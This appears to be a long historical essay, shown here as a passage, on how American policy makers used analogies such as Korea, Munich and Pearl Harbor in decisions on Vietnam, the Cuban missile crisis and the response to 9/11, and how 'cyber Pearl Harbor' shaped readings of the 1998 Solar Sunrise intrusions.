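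This was an argument about the stakes, and the French example did not help much with it. France had lost a colony, but no other country's safety depended on its promise to stay, whereas officials in Washington believed that many countries depended on the American promise. John McNaughton, one of McNamara's assistant secretaries, weighted the American aims as 70% avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20% keeping territory out of Chinese hands and 10% giving the South Vietnamese a freer life, according to Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*. Someone who ranked the aims this way could accept most of what Ball said about the war's prospects and still support fighting.

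### Why Korea came to mind, and why it stayed

Khong explains the choice of analogy by how easily people recall recent and superficially similar cases. The Korean War was recent, and Korea, like Vietnam, was an Asian country divided between a communist north and an anti-communist south. Rusk had also worked on the war as an official in 1950. None of this helps predict whether a foreign army can defeat guerrillas who live among the population.

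The same thing happened in 1975, in a case Khong mentions briefly. When Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez*, President Gerald Ford and Henry Kissinger, his secretary of state, thought of the *Pueblo*, which North Korea, another Asian communist state, had seized in 1968. They read the new seizure as another attempt to humiliate the United States. Anxious to avoid long negotiations like Johnson's over the *Pueblo*, they sent a rescue force. The crew came home, but more rescuers died than there were hostages.

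Ball came to his analogy in much the same way. He had been a lawyer for the French government and had watched its war closely. He turned out to be right about Vietnam, but that does not mean he had a better method than Rusk for choosing analogies.

Khong's other psychological claim, which is close to Jervis's, is that people who have adopted an analogy tend to keep it despite evidence against it. The weakness of the government in Saigon is an example. McNamara expected the premier, Nguyen Cao Ky, to fall soon. Ball saw this as a reason to leave, and said that helping a country with a stable government would be a vastly different story. Lodge said that Saigon had no tradition of national government, and concluded that the United States should do what it thought necessary regardless of what that government did. Those who saw the war as an invasion thought a weak ally needed more help, while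 those who saw it as the French war over again took the weakness as a sign that the cause was already lost.

Officials could be critical of analogies when they wanted to be. Ball tested the Korean analogy point by point, and Bundy did the same with Dien Bien Phu. Each criticized the analogy that weakened the case for the policy he preferred.

### Causes or justifications?

That pattern gives some support to scholars who see analogies as advocacy. The Strategist makes a similar point about recent comparisons with Munich, arguing that people typically use an analogy when they already have a motive for the conclusion. Officials also try to persuade each other in private, so the private use of an analogy does not show whether it shaped their thinking. Lodge was speaking to a president who was about to decide, or who may already have decided. On 17 July, McNamara's deputy, Cyrus Vance, had cabled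 McNamara in Saigon that Johnson intended to go ahead with the larger deployment. If Johnson had already decided, nothing said on 21 July can have formed the decision, although the discussion may still show how the people in the room had come to think as they did.

Khong accepts that officials used analogies to justify policies, but he argues from the details of what they chose that analogies also shaped their thinking. The use of Korea supports his view, because the comparison was a poor way to win support for a war. More than 30,000 Americans had died in Korea for a stalemate, and Ball could use the same facts to argue against the build-up. Someone who only wanted a slogan would have cited Munich and not mentioned Korea. Officials kept returning to Korea in private, even though it was an unwelcome reminder that China might intervene, which suggests they believed they could learn from it.

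Another objection is that analogies are not needed to explain why Johnson fought for South Vietnam. Since the late 1940s American governments had followed a policy of containment, which meant stopping communism from spreading. That policy alone would lead one to expect him to fight. Khong replies that containment explains the inclination to intervene but not the form the intervention took, because it is compatible with every option that offered some hope of holding the South, from a modest build-up to all-out bombing. Officials also had to see the war as communist expansion, rather than a Vietnamese quarrel, before the policy applied to it.

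The events of 1954 partly support Khong. Dwight Eisenhower was as committed to containment as Johnson, yet he let Dien Bien Phu fall without sending American forces. But the Korean War was still a fresh memory then, and many American generals had learned from it never to fight on the Asian mainland again. That lesson was still part of the debate in 1965. *Bundys analysis July 1965* (Bundy, 1965) lists among the objections to the war that the country was about to do what MacArthur and others had warned against for twenty years.

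So the Korean War could support either staying out of Vietnam or intervening with limits. One can predict Johnson's choice from it only by already knowing which lesson he and his advisers took. Khong rightly looks for that lesson in the documents, but a researcher who knows what Johnson chose will more easily notice the lesson that matches. Khong explains well why Johnson sent troops to the South but did not invade the North. He is less convincing on whether Johnson would have withdrawn if nobody had remembered Korea or Munich, because the fear of losing face was so strong. That fear also came partly from the 1930s, since the belief that one broken promise invites attacks elsewhere was part of what people meant by Munich.

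### Munich and China

The forecast in the scribbled note did not come true. South Vietnam fell in 1975 and communists took power in Cambodia and Laos the same year, but Thailand did not follow and no world war began. Defenders of the war argue that ten years of fighting gave Thailand and its neighbours time to grow stronger. As with Truman's forecast about Korea, nobody can know what would have happened if the United States had not fought.

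In 2021 Khong warned the new Biden administration against comparing a crisis over Taiwan or the South China Sea to Munich. He gives three reasons for the analogy's influence on Americans. It supports their flattering view of the United States as a power that acts in time, and it links every concession to a loss of credibility. It also rests on the unproven claim that firmness in 1938 would have stopped Hitler and prevented the war, which lets policy makers imagine a successful outcome. Khong thinks the analogy inflates the stakes, takes moral certainty for granted and pushes leaders towards force.

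He does not say that force would always be wrong. If leaders decide to use it, he wants them to base the decision on the facts of the case, clear strategic principles and international law, without mentioning Munich. This is sensible advice, but dropping the name would not be enough. A principle such as "never let an ally down" can rest on the same untested forecast as the analogy, and it is harder to question because it no longer refers to an event that anyone could check. Khong is comfortable with some borrowing from the past. He describes a 2019 plan for living with China, by Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan, as levelheaded. Campbell and Sullivan, who later became senior Biden officials, rejected a new Cold War but wanted to copy the military hotlines and arms control agreements of the first one. One can judge whether a hotline would work between Washington and Beijing today without first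 deciding whether China's leaders resemble anyone in particular.

Others would counter the Munich analogy with 1914. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in a journal issue summarized in Chatham House's *International relations* (2022), urges Americans thinking about China to remember how the powers sleepwalked into the First World War. If warships collided near Taiwan, an official thinking of 1914 would want to keep the ships apart until somebody had established what happened, rather than send more, as an official thinking of Munich would.

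## Pearl Harbor as a precedent in 1962 and 2001

American officials have used Pearl Harbor to argue both for and against force, whereas people who cite Munich are nearly always arguing for firmness. In October 1962, the Pearl Harbor analogy helped persuade President John F. Kennedy not to bomb Cuba without warning. In September 2001, it helped President George W. Bush present a terrorist attack as the start of a long war.

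### What people remember about 1941

At about eight in the morning on Sunday, 7 December 1941, 353 Japanese aircraft attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. *Pearl Harbor in Reverse* (Tierney 2007) reports that they damaged or destroyed 21 ships and nearly 350 aircraft and killed more than 2,400 Americans. The next day President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to declare war, calling 7 December "a date which will live in infamy". The attack ended the movement to keep the United States out of the war, and the country mobilized and fought until Japan surrendered in 1945. In the remembered version, a foreign state strikes without warning, and the nation unites and wins a total victory.

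This version omits the long crisis that preceded the attack. History News Network's *The Failure of Imagination* recounts that tension between the United States and Japan had been rising for a decade, since Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. Jeffrey Record, in a study of Japan's decision for war, writes that by the autumn of 1941 Japan could only choose between economic suffocation and giving up its empire on the Asian mainland. Goldman and Arquilla (2014), in *Cyber Analogies*, note that the attack was no "bolt from the blue", since it came when relations were at their lowest point. Commanders had received warnings, but their response left the fleet more exposed to an air attack.

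Before Pearl Harbor, American officials knew that Japan had opened its 1904 war with Russia with a surprise attack, and they thought it might well begin its next war the same way. The precedent helped them anticipate the method of attack but not the location, and few of them expected Hawaii.

Nobody had to work out who had attacked Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt named Japan in the first sentence of his speech to Congress the next day. Anyone who compares an ambiguous attack to Pearl Harbor is therefore using a case in which attribution was never a problem.

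### Wohlstetter's signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor*, the military analyst Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) asked how a country that could read secret Japanese codes had been so unprepared. She concluded that there had been signals of an attack on Hawaii, but analysts could not pick them out from a mass of incomplete and conflicting information, which she called noise. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* lists some of the reasons. Other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had made people less watchful. American planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

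Many of the signals were weak evidence of an attack on Hawaii, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. A message showing that Japan was preparing for war was almost as probable if the target was the Philippines as if it was Hawaii. Such messages look like much stronger evidence to an investigator who already knows the target.

Prejudice also helped make the attack a surprise. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, had received a "war warning" on 27 November. He later told a lawyer for the congressional inquiry, in crudely racist language, that he had never thought the Japanese could carry out such an attack so far from home.

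The popular lesson of Pearl Harbor is to stay armed and alert. Staying alert is difficult, Wohlstetter found, because a more alert government also raises more false alarms, and each one makes the next warning easier to dismiss. Her work gives people a reason to ask, after an ambiguous attack, what else could have produced the same evidence, but the popular memory of Pearl Harbor is more likely to make them feel that they have already waited too long.

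### October 1962: the United States in Japan's role

Wohlstetter's book came out in June 1962. That October, American intelligence discovered that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. There had been no attack, but the Soviet purpose was uncertain, and Kennedy suspected it had more to do with Berlin than with Cuba. He discussed how to respond with about a dozen advisers, known as the Executive Committee or ExComm, and secretly taped many of the meetings. Tierney used the tapes to trace who brought up Pearl Harbor, when, and what happened next.

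At first nearly everyone favoured bombing the sites without warning, before the missiles were ready to fire. On 16 October Kennedy said that the United States would "certainly" take them out. His brother Robert, the attorney general, wanted to invade and wondered aloud about staging a pretext. That evening General Marshall Carter, the deputy director of the CIA, became the first to mention Pearl Harbor, as a warning about consequences. He said that a surprise attack frightened him because it would be the beginning of something rather than the end.

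The next day others used Pearl Harbor as a moral argument against a surprise attack. John McCone, the director of the CIA, wrote that if the United States struck without warning, it would have to live with a "Pearl Harbor indictment". George Ball noted in a memorandum that the United States had tried Japanese leaders as war criminals for the attack on Pearl Harbor. He repeated the comparison in front of Kennedy on 18 October, saying that striking without warning was conduct one might expect of the Soviet Union but not of the United States.

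Until then Kennedy had objected to a warning. Soon afterwards he suggested announcing the discovery on Friday and bombing on Saturday, so that "it isn't Pearl Harbor in that sense". When General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed attacking on a Sunday, Kennedy remarked that Sunday had "historic disadvantages". Robert Kennedy said that Ball had "a hell of a good point".

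By 19 October Robert Kennedy was making the argument himself. According to Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), he said that an air strike would be very difficult for the president "with all the memory of Pearl Harbor". He added that a sneak attack was not in the American tradition and would kill thousands of Cubans and many Russians without warning. He wanted action that left the Soviets room to pull back.

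In a better-known version, Robert Kennedy opposed the strike from the start. In his memoir *Thirteen Days*, Kennedy (1969) says he passed the president a note during the early talk of an air strike that read, "I now know how Tojo felt when he was planning Pearl Harbor." Hideki Tojo was Japan's prime minister in 1941. Nobody has found the note, and on the tapes Kennedy was still calling for an invasion on the first day. Tierney doubts the story and concludes that the Pearl Harbor analogy turned Kennedy from a hawk into an opponent of the strike.

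The same analogy was also a reason to be angry at the Soviets and distrust them. During the crisis Robert Kennedy sent a journalist to tell a Soviet intelligence officer that the president was angry, and that events in Cuba reminded him of Japan's deception before Pearl Harbor. This comparison put the Soviet Union in Japan's place, whereas Ball and Robert Kennedy put the United States there when they argued for restraint.

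Secretary of State Dean Rusk cast the United States as the victim again, but still drew a cautious lesson. In the transcript *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he recalls that Americans had a "clear conscience" in the Second World War because of the Japanese attack and Hitler's conduct. He thought they would accept great danger again only if their government had first tried everything reasonable. This was a reason to consult the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, before any strike.

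### Acheson and LeMay object

Dean Acheson, who had been Truman's secretary of state, was advising Kennedy from outside the government. When the president told him that an immediate strike would be "Pearl Harbor in reverse", Acheson called the comparison silly. He later explained that Japan had attacked without provocation, thousands of miles from its own shores, whereas the Soviet Union was secretly placing weapons ninety miles from the American coast and denying it. The Monroe Doctrine had warned European powers to keep out of the Americas about 140 years earlier, and Acheson asked how much more warning anyone needed.

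General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, used a different analogy when he met Kennedy on 19 October. According to the transcript in *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001), he said that a blockade would give the Soviets time to hide their missiles and would end in a war fought at a disadvantage. "This is almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich," he told the president. The remark was also a personal jab, because Kennedy's father had disgraced himself politically by supporting appeasement as ambassador to Britain in 1938.

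Kennedy cited the events of 1956, when the Soviet Union crushed an uprising in Hungary while Britain and France were attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal. He thought the Soviets might take Berlin in the same way if he attacked Cuba. LeMay cited Lebanon in reply, where American marines had landed in 1958 and the Soviets had backed off. The four precedents supported conflicting courses of action, and the officials had no agreed way of choosing between them.

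One disagreement was about a factual question that could be checked without history. Kennedy and LeMay both worried that the Soviets would move the missiles into the woods if warned. Naftali and Zelikow note that the mobile missiles were far too large for dense woods, but American officials took several more days to realize this.

### How much Pearl Harbor mattered

Kennedy settled on a blockade on 20 October and announced it two days later. By 28 October Khrushchev had agreed to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

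Tierney argues that the Pearl Harbor analogy influenced Kennedy's choice in two steps. First, it ruled out a strike without warning, which was militarily the best kind. A strike after a warning would have had to be much larger, because Cuban air defences would be ready. The warning would also have given Khrushchev time to respond and made retaliation more likely. Second, a blockade looked better when compared with this weaker option. He thinks the analogy was enough to rule out a surprise strike, though he accepts that Kennedy might have given a warning without it, for instance to let Soviet personnel leave.

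The tapes support much of this. Kennedy changed his position in private, minutes after Ball spoke. But "sufficient" is too strong. Before Kennedy changed his mind, Robert McNamara had also told him that the United States could probably keep track of the missiles after a warning, which weakened one of his main objections. Earlier in the same meeting, Rusk had read out part of a note from the diplomat Charles Bohlen, who also wanted to approach Khrushchev first. In that part, Bohlen cited the reaction of allies and the danger of a wider war, but did not mention Pearl Harbor.

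Using the comparison did not always mean opposing an air strike. On 17 October McCone warned of a "Pearl Harbor indictment", but the minutes of 19 October list him among those who agreed with a quick air strike. They do not record whether he still wanted a warning before the strike.

Tierney writes that Kennedy never seriously considered a surprise attack again after 18 October. McNamara's notes of 21 October, published by Teaching American History as *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, make this doubtful. Kennedy ordered the military to be ready to strike from Monday morning, before his planned speech revealing the missiles. He may only have been keeping the option open, but Robert Kennedy still thought it necessary to argue that a strike would be "a Pearl Harbor type of attack".

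At the same meeting Taylor said that the Air Force could at best destroy 90% of the known missiles, which were probably no more than 60% of those on the island. A perfectly executed strike would therefore have destroyed about 54% of the missiles (0.9 × 0.6) and left more than 20 of an estimated 48. Kennedy combined the two objections when he told members of Congress that "you would do the Pearl Harbor attack and you'd only get half." The analogy probably explains why support for a surprise strike collapsed so quickly on 18 October, and the military estimates help explain why it did not recover.

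Ernest May, Richard Neustadt and Khong all thought history was used well in the missile crisis. Tierney thinks the decision was wise but the comparison with Pearl Harbor was superficial. Both the Japanese attack and the proposed strike on Cuba involved aircraft attacking an island from the sea. But in 1961 President Kennedy had backed a surprise landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs with little moral concern, perhaps because it did not look like Pearl Harbor. This criticism is fair, although Ball and Robert Kennedy needed less from the comparison than Acheson supposed. Their point was that other countries would condemn a large state for bombing a small one without warning, which could be true even if the United States and Japan had very different motives. However, they had not checked whether other countries would react this way, and Tierney doubts that many people outside the United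 States would have thought of Pearl Harbor.

### September 2001: the United States as the victim

On 11 September 2001 hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, and the attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. Within hours, Senator Chris Dodd compared them to Pearl Harbor on television (CNN 2001). Kagan's *We Must Fight This War* (2001) borrowed Roosevelt's phrase about infamy. According to PEN America's *Cultures of War*, an extract from a book by the historian John Dower, Bush dictated for his diary that night that "the Pearl Harbor of the 21st century" had taken place. Suspicion soon fell on al-Qaeda, the Islamist network led by Osama bin Laden, but a month later MIT News' *Defeating Al Qaeda* still called it the "likely author".

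Most Americans in 2001 were too young to remember Pearl Harbor, but they had heard a great deal about it recently. *September 11, Through the Prism of Pearl Harbor* (Rosenberg, 2004) describes a decade of anniversaries and best-selling books about the war, followed by a $135 million Hollywood film about Pearl Harbor that opened less than four months before September 11. Officials had been thinking about it too. The notes to *The Agony of Surprise*, a chapter of Donald Rumsfeld's memoirs, list a memo called "Pearl Harbor Post-Mortem" that he wrote as secretary of defense on 23 July 2001.

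Pearl Harbor and the September 11 attacks were both surprises that killed thousands of people and followed warnings the US government had failed to act on. But the comparison also implied that al-Qaeda was like Japan, when it differed from Japan in the respects that matter most for planning a war.

| | Japan in 1941 | Al-Qaeda in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | A state with an army, a navy and territory | A loose network across many countries |
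| Earlier dealings | Years of diplomacy and negotiation | No negotiations |
| Means | Aircraft carriers and trained pilots | Hijacked airliners |
| How a war could end | The government surrenders | Nobody can surrender for the whole network |

Bush declared a "war on terror". On 7 December 2001, speaking on an aircraft carrier, he called the terrorists "the heirs to fascism" and said they could not be appeased. The following month he described Iraq, Iran and North Korea as an "axis of evil", a phrase that recalled the alliance of Germany, Italy and Japan. Dower points out that the three countries had no comparable alliance or plans of conquest. The Pearl Harbor story had begun with an attack by a state and ended with the defeat of states, and Bush's government was again focusing on states, including Iraq, which had not carried out the September 11 attacks.

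Ten days after the September 11 attacks, Kaldor (2001), in *Understanding the Message of Tuesday's Events*, rejected the comparison with Pearl Harbor, arguing that wars between states were becoming obsolete. She thought that military force could not end borderless conflicts of this kind, which needed political cooperation. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in the MIT News article, wanted to destroy al-Qaeda but advised concentrating on that organization and avoiding "a wide crusade against all forms of terrorism". One could accept his advice and still believe that an attack on this scale justified force.

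Responsible Statecraft (2021) goes further and calls the attack a trap, meant to draw the United States into a long and exhausting war. On this view, bin Laden hoped for a response modelled on 1941. His own boasts can be read differently. History News Network quotes him as saying, more than three years before the attacks, that the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan had destroyed the myth of the superpowers. If he expected the Americans to give up quickly, he made much the same mistake as Japan's leaders, and the comparison with Pearl Harbor was better on this point than its critics allow.

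### Did the comparison change policy?

Historians and commentators disagree about how much the comparison influenced what Bush did. Rosenberg thinks that it shaped how Americans understood the attacks from the beginning, and notes that experts on television talked more often about the Second World War than about the politics of the Middle East. Dower sees more calculation in it. He argues that the White House cared less about the differences between 1941 and 2001 than about the chance to present Bush as a war president like Roosevelt. Yet he also calls borrowing from that war "natural, irresistible, almost addictive", so he does not see it as purely calculated.

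Bush probably believed the comparison to Pearl Harbor, since he made it in his diary on the evening of the attacks. But any president would have been under great pressure to attack al-Qaeda and the Taliban government that sheltered it in Afghanistan.

Bush's government also ignored large parts of the analogy. Heilbrunn's *9/11 Was No Pearl Harbor* (2026) contrasts wartime mobilization with Bush's advice to Americans to go shopping and visit Disney World. In October 2001 Rumsfeld said that the struggle would be "a lot more like a cold war than a hot war" (reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine). He expected steady pressure and the help of many countries rather than major battles. The Cold War analogy better described a campaign against a network, and it was available at the top of the government within weeks of the attacks.

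The Second World War had more influence on how widely the government defined the enemy and on what it promised would follow. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, officials cited the American occupation of Japan as evidence that a defeated country could become a friendly democracy. Bush was still making this argument in August 2005, when much of Iraq was in chaos. Even here the analogy may have served mainly to defend a decision he had made for other reasons.

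The official inquiries also revived Wohlstetter's lesson. Between January and 10 September 2001, Bush received more than forty top-secret daily briefings with entries related to bin Laden, and there were at least a dozen warnings that someone might use aircraft as weapons. Dower argues that these signals were far more numerous than those before Pearl Harbor, and he blames a failure of imagination at the top rather than noise alone. Like the inquiries after 1941, these mostly recommended reorganizing the agencies.

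Critics of the Iraq war tried to use Pearl Harbor as Robert Kennedy had. Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a historian who had advised President Kennedy, called the invasion "Pearl Harbor in reverse" because the United States, like Japan, was attacking to prevent a future danger. The argument had little effect. Tierney suggests that Pearl Harbor meant less to officials born after 1941, and that people condemned Japan for the surprise rather than for its preventive motive. The 2003 invasion was not a surprise, because the United States had been publicly threatening Iraq for months.

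## "Cyber Pearl Harbor" since 1991

Ten years before the September 11 attacks, computer security specialists had begun to warn of another Pearl Harbor, this time through computer networks. A "cyber Pearl Harbor" is a feared surprise cyberattack with catastrophic effects on a country's military or infrastructure. Truman and Johnson used analogies to understand wars that had already started, but this one mostly describes an attack that has not yet happened. American officials therefore had the analogy before they had an incident to apply it to.

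### Where the phrase came from

Wikipedia's article on Winn Schwartau, a computer security analyst, credits him with coining "electronic Pearl Harbor" in testimony to Congress in 1991. *Defining, Evaluating, Preparing for and Responding to a Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Straub, 2021) names three other people with some claim to the phrase, including John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense in the late 1990s. In 1995 Ronald Gove, who worked for a defense contractor, told a conference that the country was facing an electronic Pearl Harbor. According to Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet, he thought a person with a PC, a modem, a little skill and a lot of patience could do great damage.

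That changed the analogy considerably. Only a naval power could have attacked Hawaii in 1941, but if Gove was right, almost anyone could carry out the new version, and the victim might not know whom to fight.

By January 1998, "Electronic Pearl Harbor" was a heading in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in Cyberspace*, above a passage on a presidential commission that had studied threats to infrastructure. That same year, George Smith objected in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the menacing scenarios had remained only scenarios. According to HITB, Hamre, however, told a Senate committee in March 1999 that an electronic Pearl Harbor was a credible threat, and he was more worried about civilian infrastructure than about military defences.

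The best-known warning came on 11 October 2012 from Leon Panetta, then secretary of defense. He described attackers derailing passenger trains, contaminating the water of major cities and shutting down the power grid across large parts of the country. He said such an attack would "paralyze and shock the nation". He was still giving the warning in 2019.

Other people have applied the phrase to past events. Straub notes that the director of the National Security Agency used it for North Korea's attack on the film company Sony, which was meant to stop a film's release. Lawson and Valeriano (2020), in *The Russian 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' That Wasn't*, complain that some people thought they had seen two cyber Pearl Harbors within two months. One was SolarWinds, a spying operation that reached its victims through software updates. The other, the supposed hacking of the 2020 presidential election,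 never happened.

### Lawson and Middleton's study

*Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton, 2019) traces the analogy through American public debate from 1991 until just before Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election. Using content analysis and rhetorical analysis, Lawson and Middleton found that the phrase kept largely the same meaning, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure with catastrophic physical effects. They also found that government officials did the most to promote the fear and that the news media repeated their claims uncritically, even though officials often had little evidence and were vague about who might attack.

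This vagueness matters if an ambiguous attack occurs. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011), an earlier working paper, describes how the expected attacker kept changing. Experts in the 1990s feared terrorists and other non-state groups. The Bush administration first worried about states, then about terrorists after September 11, and then about states again, including Iraq, as the 2003 war approached. The imagined attack stayed much the same, but the adversary compared to Japan was whichever one the United States feared most at the time.

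Straub doubts that "cyber Pearl Harbor" has one meaning. Some writers use it for complacency, or for infrastructure that a society leaves undefended until a massive attack. Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, spoke of "daily digital Pearl Harbors", and he can hardly have meant national catastrophes. Straub collects definitions without counting them, so his examples are compatible with Lawson and Middleton's finding that one meaning dominated. More usefully, he suggests that speakers specify which aspect of the 1941 attack they have in mind: the attacker's goal, the event itself or its impact. Japan wanted to break the American will to fight, but the attack strengthened it. An incident can resemble Pearl Harbor in one of these respects but not the others.

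In an article for C4ISRNET, Lawson and Middleton went further and called the analogy a dangerous distraction. Russia's 2016 operation looked nothing like the catastrophe officials had predicted, and Lawson and Middleton cite several experts who think the fixation on infrastructure left the United States exposed. One of them, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said the country had built a "cyber Maginot Line", an analogy to the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

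The evidence for this charge is thin. Months before the election James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat, so the fixation was not shared at the top of the intelligence community. Blaming the analogy would require evidence that agencies neglected election interference because they were busy guarding power stations, and a study of public statements cannot provide that. Lawson and Middleton do say that officials also used the phrase in internal planning, as in a March 2012 memorandum titled "Preventing a Pearl Harbor Environment" by General Keith Alexander, the head of US Cyber Command. But an official can use the phrase in private and still pay attention to other dangers. The fear for the power grid also had some basis, since Straub counts two blackouts in Ukraine caused by cyberattacks.

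### Solar Sunrise, February 1998

On 1 February 1998 the Defense Department began detecting intrusions into its unclassified computers. The FBI called the case Solar Sunrise. Hamre described it as the most organized and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen.

The United States was then close to war with Iraq. The National Security Archive (2023) recounts that Iraq had expelled American weapons inspectors in October 1997 and declared three sites off limits in January. By 6 February Washington was sending about 2,000 marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf. The intruders were inside systems holding logistics, pay and personnel data, which the military needed to move its forces.

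The intruders also seemed skilled. According to the FBI (1998), they got in through a known flaw in the Solaris operating system, installed a program that captured network traffic, left a back door, and then repaired the flaw. They concentrated on the servers that translate internet names into numerical addresses. A base that lost such a server could no longer communicate electronically with the outside world.

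| Date in 1998 | What happened | What officials believed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 February | The Pentagon detects intrusions and the Air Force alerts the FBI | Culprit unknown, timing alarming |
| 9 February | The FBI briefs its field offices | Motive "not known": perhaps a Dutch hackers' game, perhaps a link to the Gulf |
| 13 February | A trade newsletter breaks the story | Some suspect associates of Saddam Hussein, others Dutch hackers |
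| 18 February | The attorney general has ordered all necessary resources for the case | Scale and timing still cause "major concerns" |
| 25 February | Agents search two homes in California | Two teenagers confess |

The teenagers, both 16, had been working with an older teenager in Israel, Ehud Tenenbaum, who called himself "The Analyzer". The Israeli authorities had arrested him by 18 March.

Officials disagreed throughout. *Pentagon Looks For Answers To Massive Computer Attack* (Lardner and Hess, 1998), a trade newsletter story, quotes a senior Pentagon official, Tony Valletta, as saying that the department might be overreacting to normal hacker activity. According to *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998), Hamre said in March, when he already knew the answer, that after about the first week he and his colleagues were convinced it was "probably hackers", but that an overseas element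 left them unsure. On 18 February, the FBI was still telling its field offices in *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998) that the Defense Department was seriously concerned about the timing. Hamre may well have leaned towards the hacker explanation by the second week, but evidently not firmly enough to calm the Pentagon.

The intruders had reached a Navy computer through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few internet gateways into Iraq. This was much weaker evidence of Iraqi involvement than it looked, because hackers commonly route their connections through several countries. Suppose (the figures are invented) that Iraqi intruders would have used Emirnet half the time and other hackers one time in ten. An investigator who initially put the chance of Iraqi involvement at 1% should then have raised it to about 5%. One who started at 30% because of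 the crisis in the Gulf would have reached 68%.

The timing was a weak clue too. Hamre said that people tried to break into the Pentagon's computers every day, so some attempts were bound to coincide with any crisis. He said these intrusions stood out because they were more frequent and more systematic than usual.

### The precedents officials had in mind

In their messages of 9 and 18 February, FBI officials based their concern on the military build-up and did not mention Pearl Harbor. Two more recent events seem to have had more influence. One was Eligible Receiver, a 1997 government exercise in which a National Security Agency team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban attackers who tried to change American policy by striking infrastructure and military networks. Less than a year later, officials saw what looked like the same attack, carried out by Iraq.

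The other precedent was a rumour from the 1991 Gulf War that Dutch hackers had stolen American military secrets and offered them to Saddam Hussein. Specialists at the National Security Agency now thought that the "language" of the attacks pointed to Dutch hackers. The rumour made it possible to suspect both hackers and Iraq, so evidence that the intruders were amateurs did not clear Iraq. In the press, the Daily Mail's *BRITONS HACK INTO PENTAGON* (1998) blamed British hackers on 26 February, the day after the confessions.

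The phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" may still have had an indirect effect, since people who had heard it for years would more readily see a pattern of break-ins as the start of a war. But the exercise and the crisis are enough to explain the suspicion of Iraq.

### What slowed the response

The intruders had routed their connections through Harvard, the University of Maryland, other universities and commercial internet providers. To get a court order for their records, investigators had to give specific facts showing that the records were relevant to a criminal case. Harvard handed over system records on 13 February, but eleven days later the FBI was still collecting Harvard users' consent for a full backup. There was also confusion over who was in charge, because the case involved the military, the police and private companies.

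The legal process took time, but it solved the case. Freeh (1998), the director of the FBI, reported that the search warrants rested partly on a court-approved wiretap. Meanwhile, the Pentagon put staff on 24-hour shifts, set up a crisis team, and monitored and cleaned its computers. These measures were expensive, but they made sense whether the intruder was working for Saddam Hussein or was a schoolboy acting on his own.

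Hamre still took the episode as a warning. In March he toured European capitals, telling NATO allies that the same thing could happen to them. He had a point, since two teenagers had shown that the networks were easy to enter, though not that any state was planning to attack them. Five years later, as another war against Iraq approached, *Iraqi Computer Attacks Feared* (Lichtblau, 2003) reported an FBI centre's warning that pro-Iraqi hackers might be behind a rise in electronic attacks. The base rate had not changed much, and investigators had seen in 1998 how far timing alone could mislead them.

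### Wirtz's version

James Wirtz, a scholar of intelligence and surprise attack, makes the most careful case for the analogy in the 2014 Naval Postgraduate School report that Goldman and Arquilla edited for Cyber Command. He takes from 1941 the relationship between a strong state and a weaker one that wants something it could never win in an open fight.

He argues that a weaker state, aware of its weakness, looks for a way to keep its opponent off the battlefield for a short time. American forces depend on computer networks to find targets, move supplies and coordinate units, so disabling the networks could keep them out of the fight with little bloodshed. The weaker state then uses the interval to seize what it wants with conventional forces, and Washington must either accept the loss or start a war to reverse it. Japan's planners made a similar bet when they promised their leaders about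 six months of freedom in the Pacific.

Wirtz also argues that warnings might fail because analysts in the stronger state know the attacker would lose a long war. Like American planners in 1941, they dismiss a plan to start one as too foolish to be real. He thinks threatening harsher retaliation would not help much, because the attacker is already betting that the victim will prefer not to retaliate. He would rather make the attack unlikely to work by keeping spare systems, constantly changing networks, and having units practise with degraded computers.

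This analogy is much better than Panetta's because Wirtz identifies the features that matter and explains how they would produce the result. It also makes attribution easier, since a state that sends troops across a border has identified itself. However, it would not have prevented the mistake of 1998. Iraq was the weaker side in a severe crisis, American forces were on the move, and someone had broken into their logistics computers. All of this fitted Wirtz's pattern, but the intruders were teenagers. Even a well-constructed analogy can only suggest what evidence to look for, such as Iraqi troop movements that matched the intrusions.

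Wirtz acknowledged that no such attack had yet taken place. In the nearest cases since 2008, the roles were reversed, with Russia attacking far weaker countries. It coordinated cyberattacks with its invasion of Georgia that year and used them again when it seized Crimea in 2014. Lawson and Middleton judge that the cyberattacks in Ukraine had limited immediate effects.

The Carnegie Endowment's later collection, *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (Perkovich and Levite, 2017), includes a chapter titled "Why a Digital Pearl Harbor Makes Sense . . . and Is Possible". Several of the book's essays are revised from the 2014 report, whose editors held that weaker powers have historically used surprise to keep stronger ones from responding. Perkovich and Levite defend analogies in general by arguing that people will use them anyway. Officials in seven countries told them that they and their colleagues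 often draw on history when dealing with cyber threats, and the editors think much of the benefit comes from finding where a comparison fails. Their book offers 14 analogies, including the railway timetables of 1914 and the privateers who raided ships for governments. Reading all of them makes a reader less likely to treat Pearl Harbor as the only possible model.

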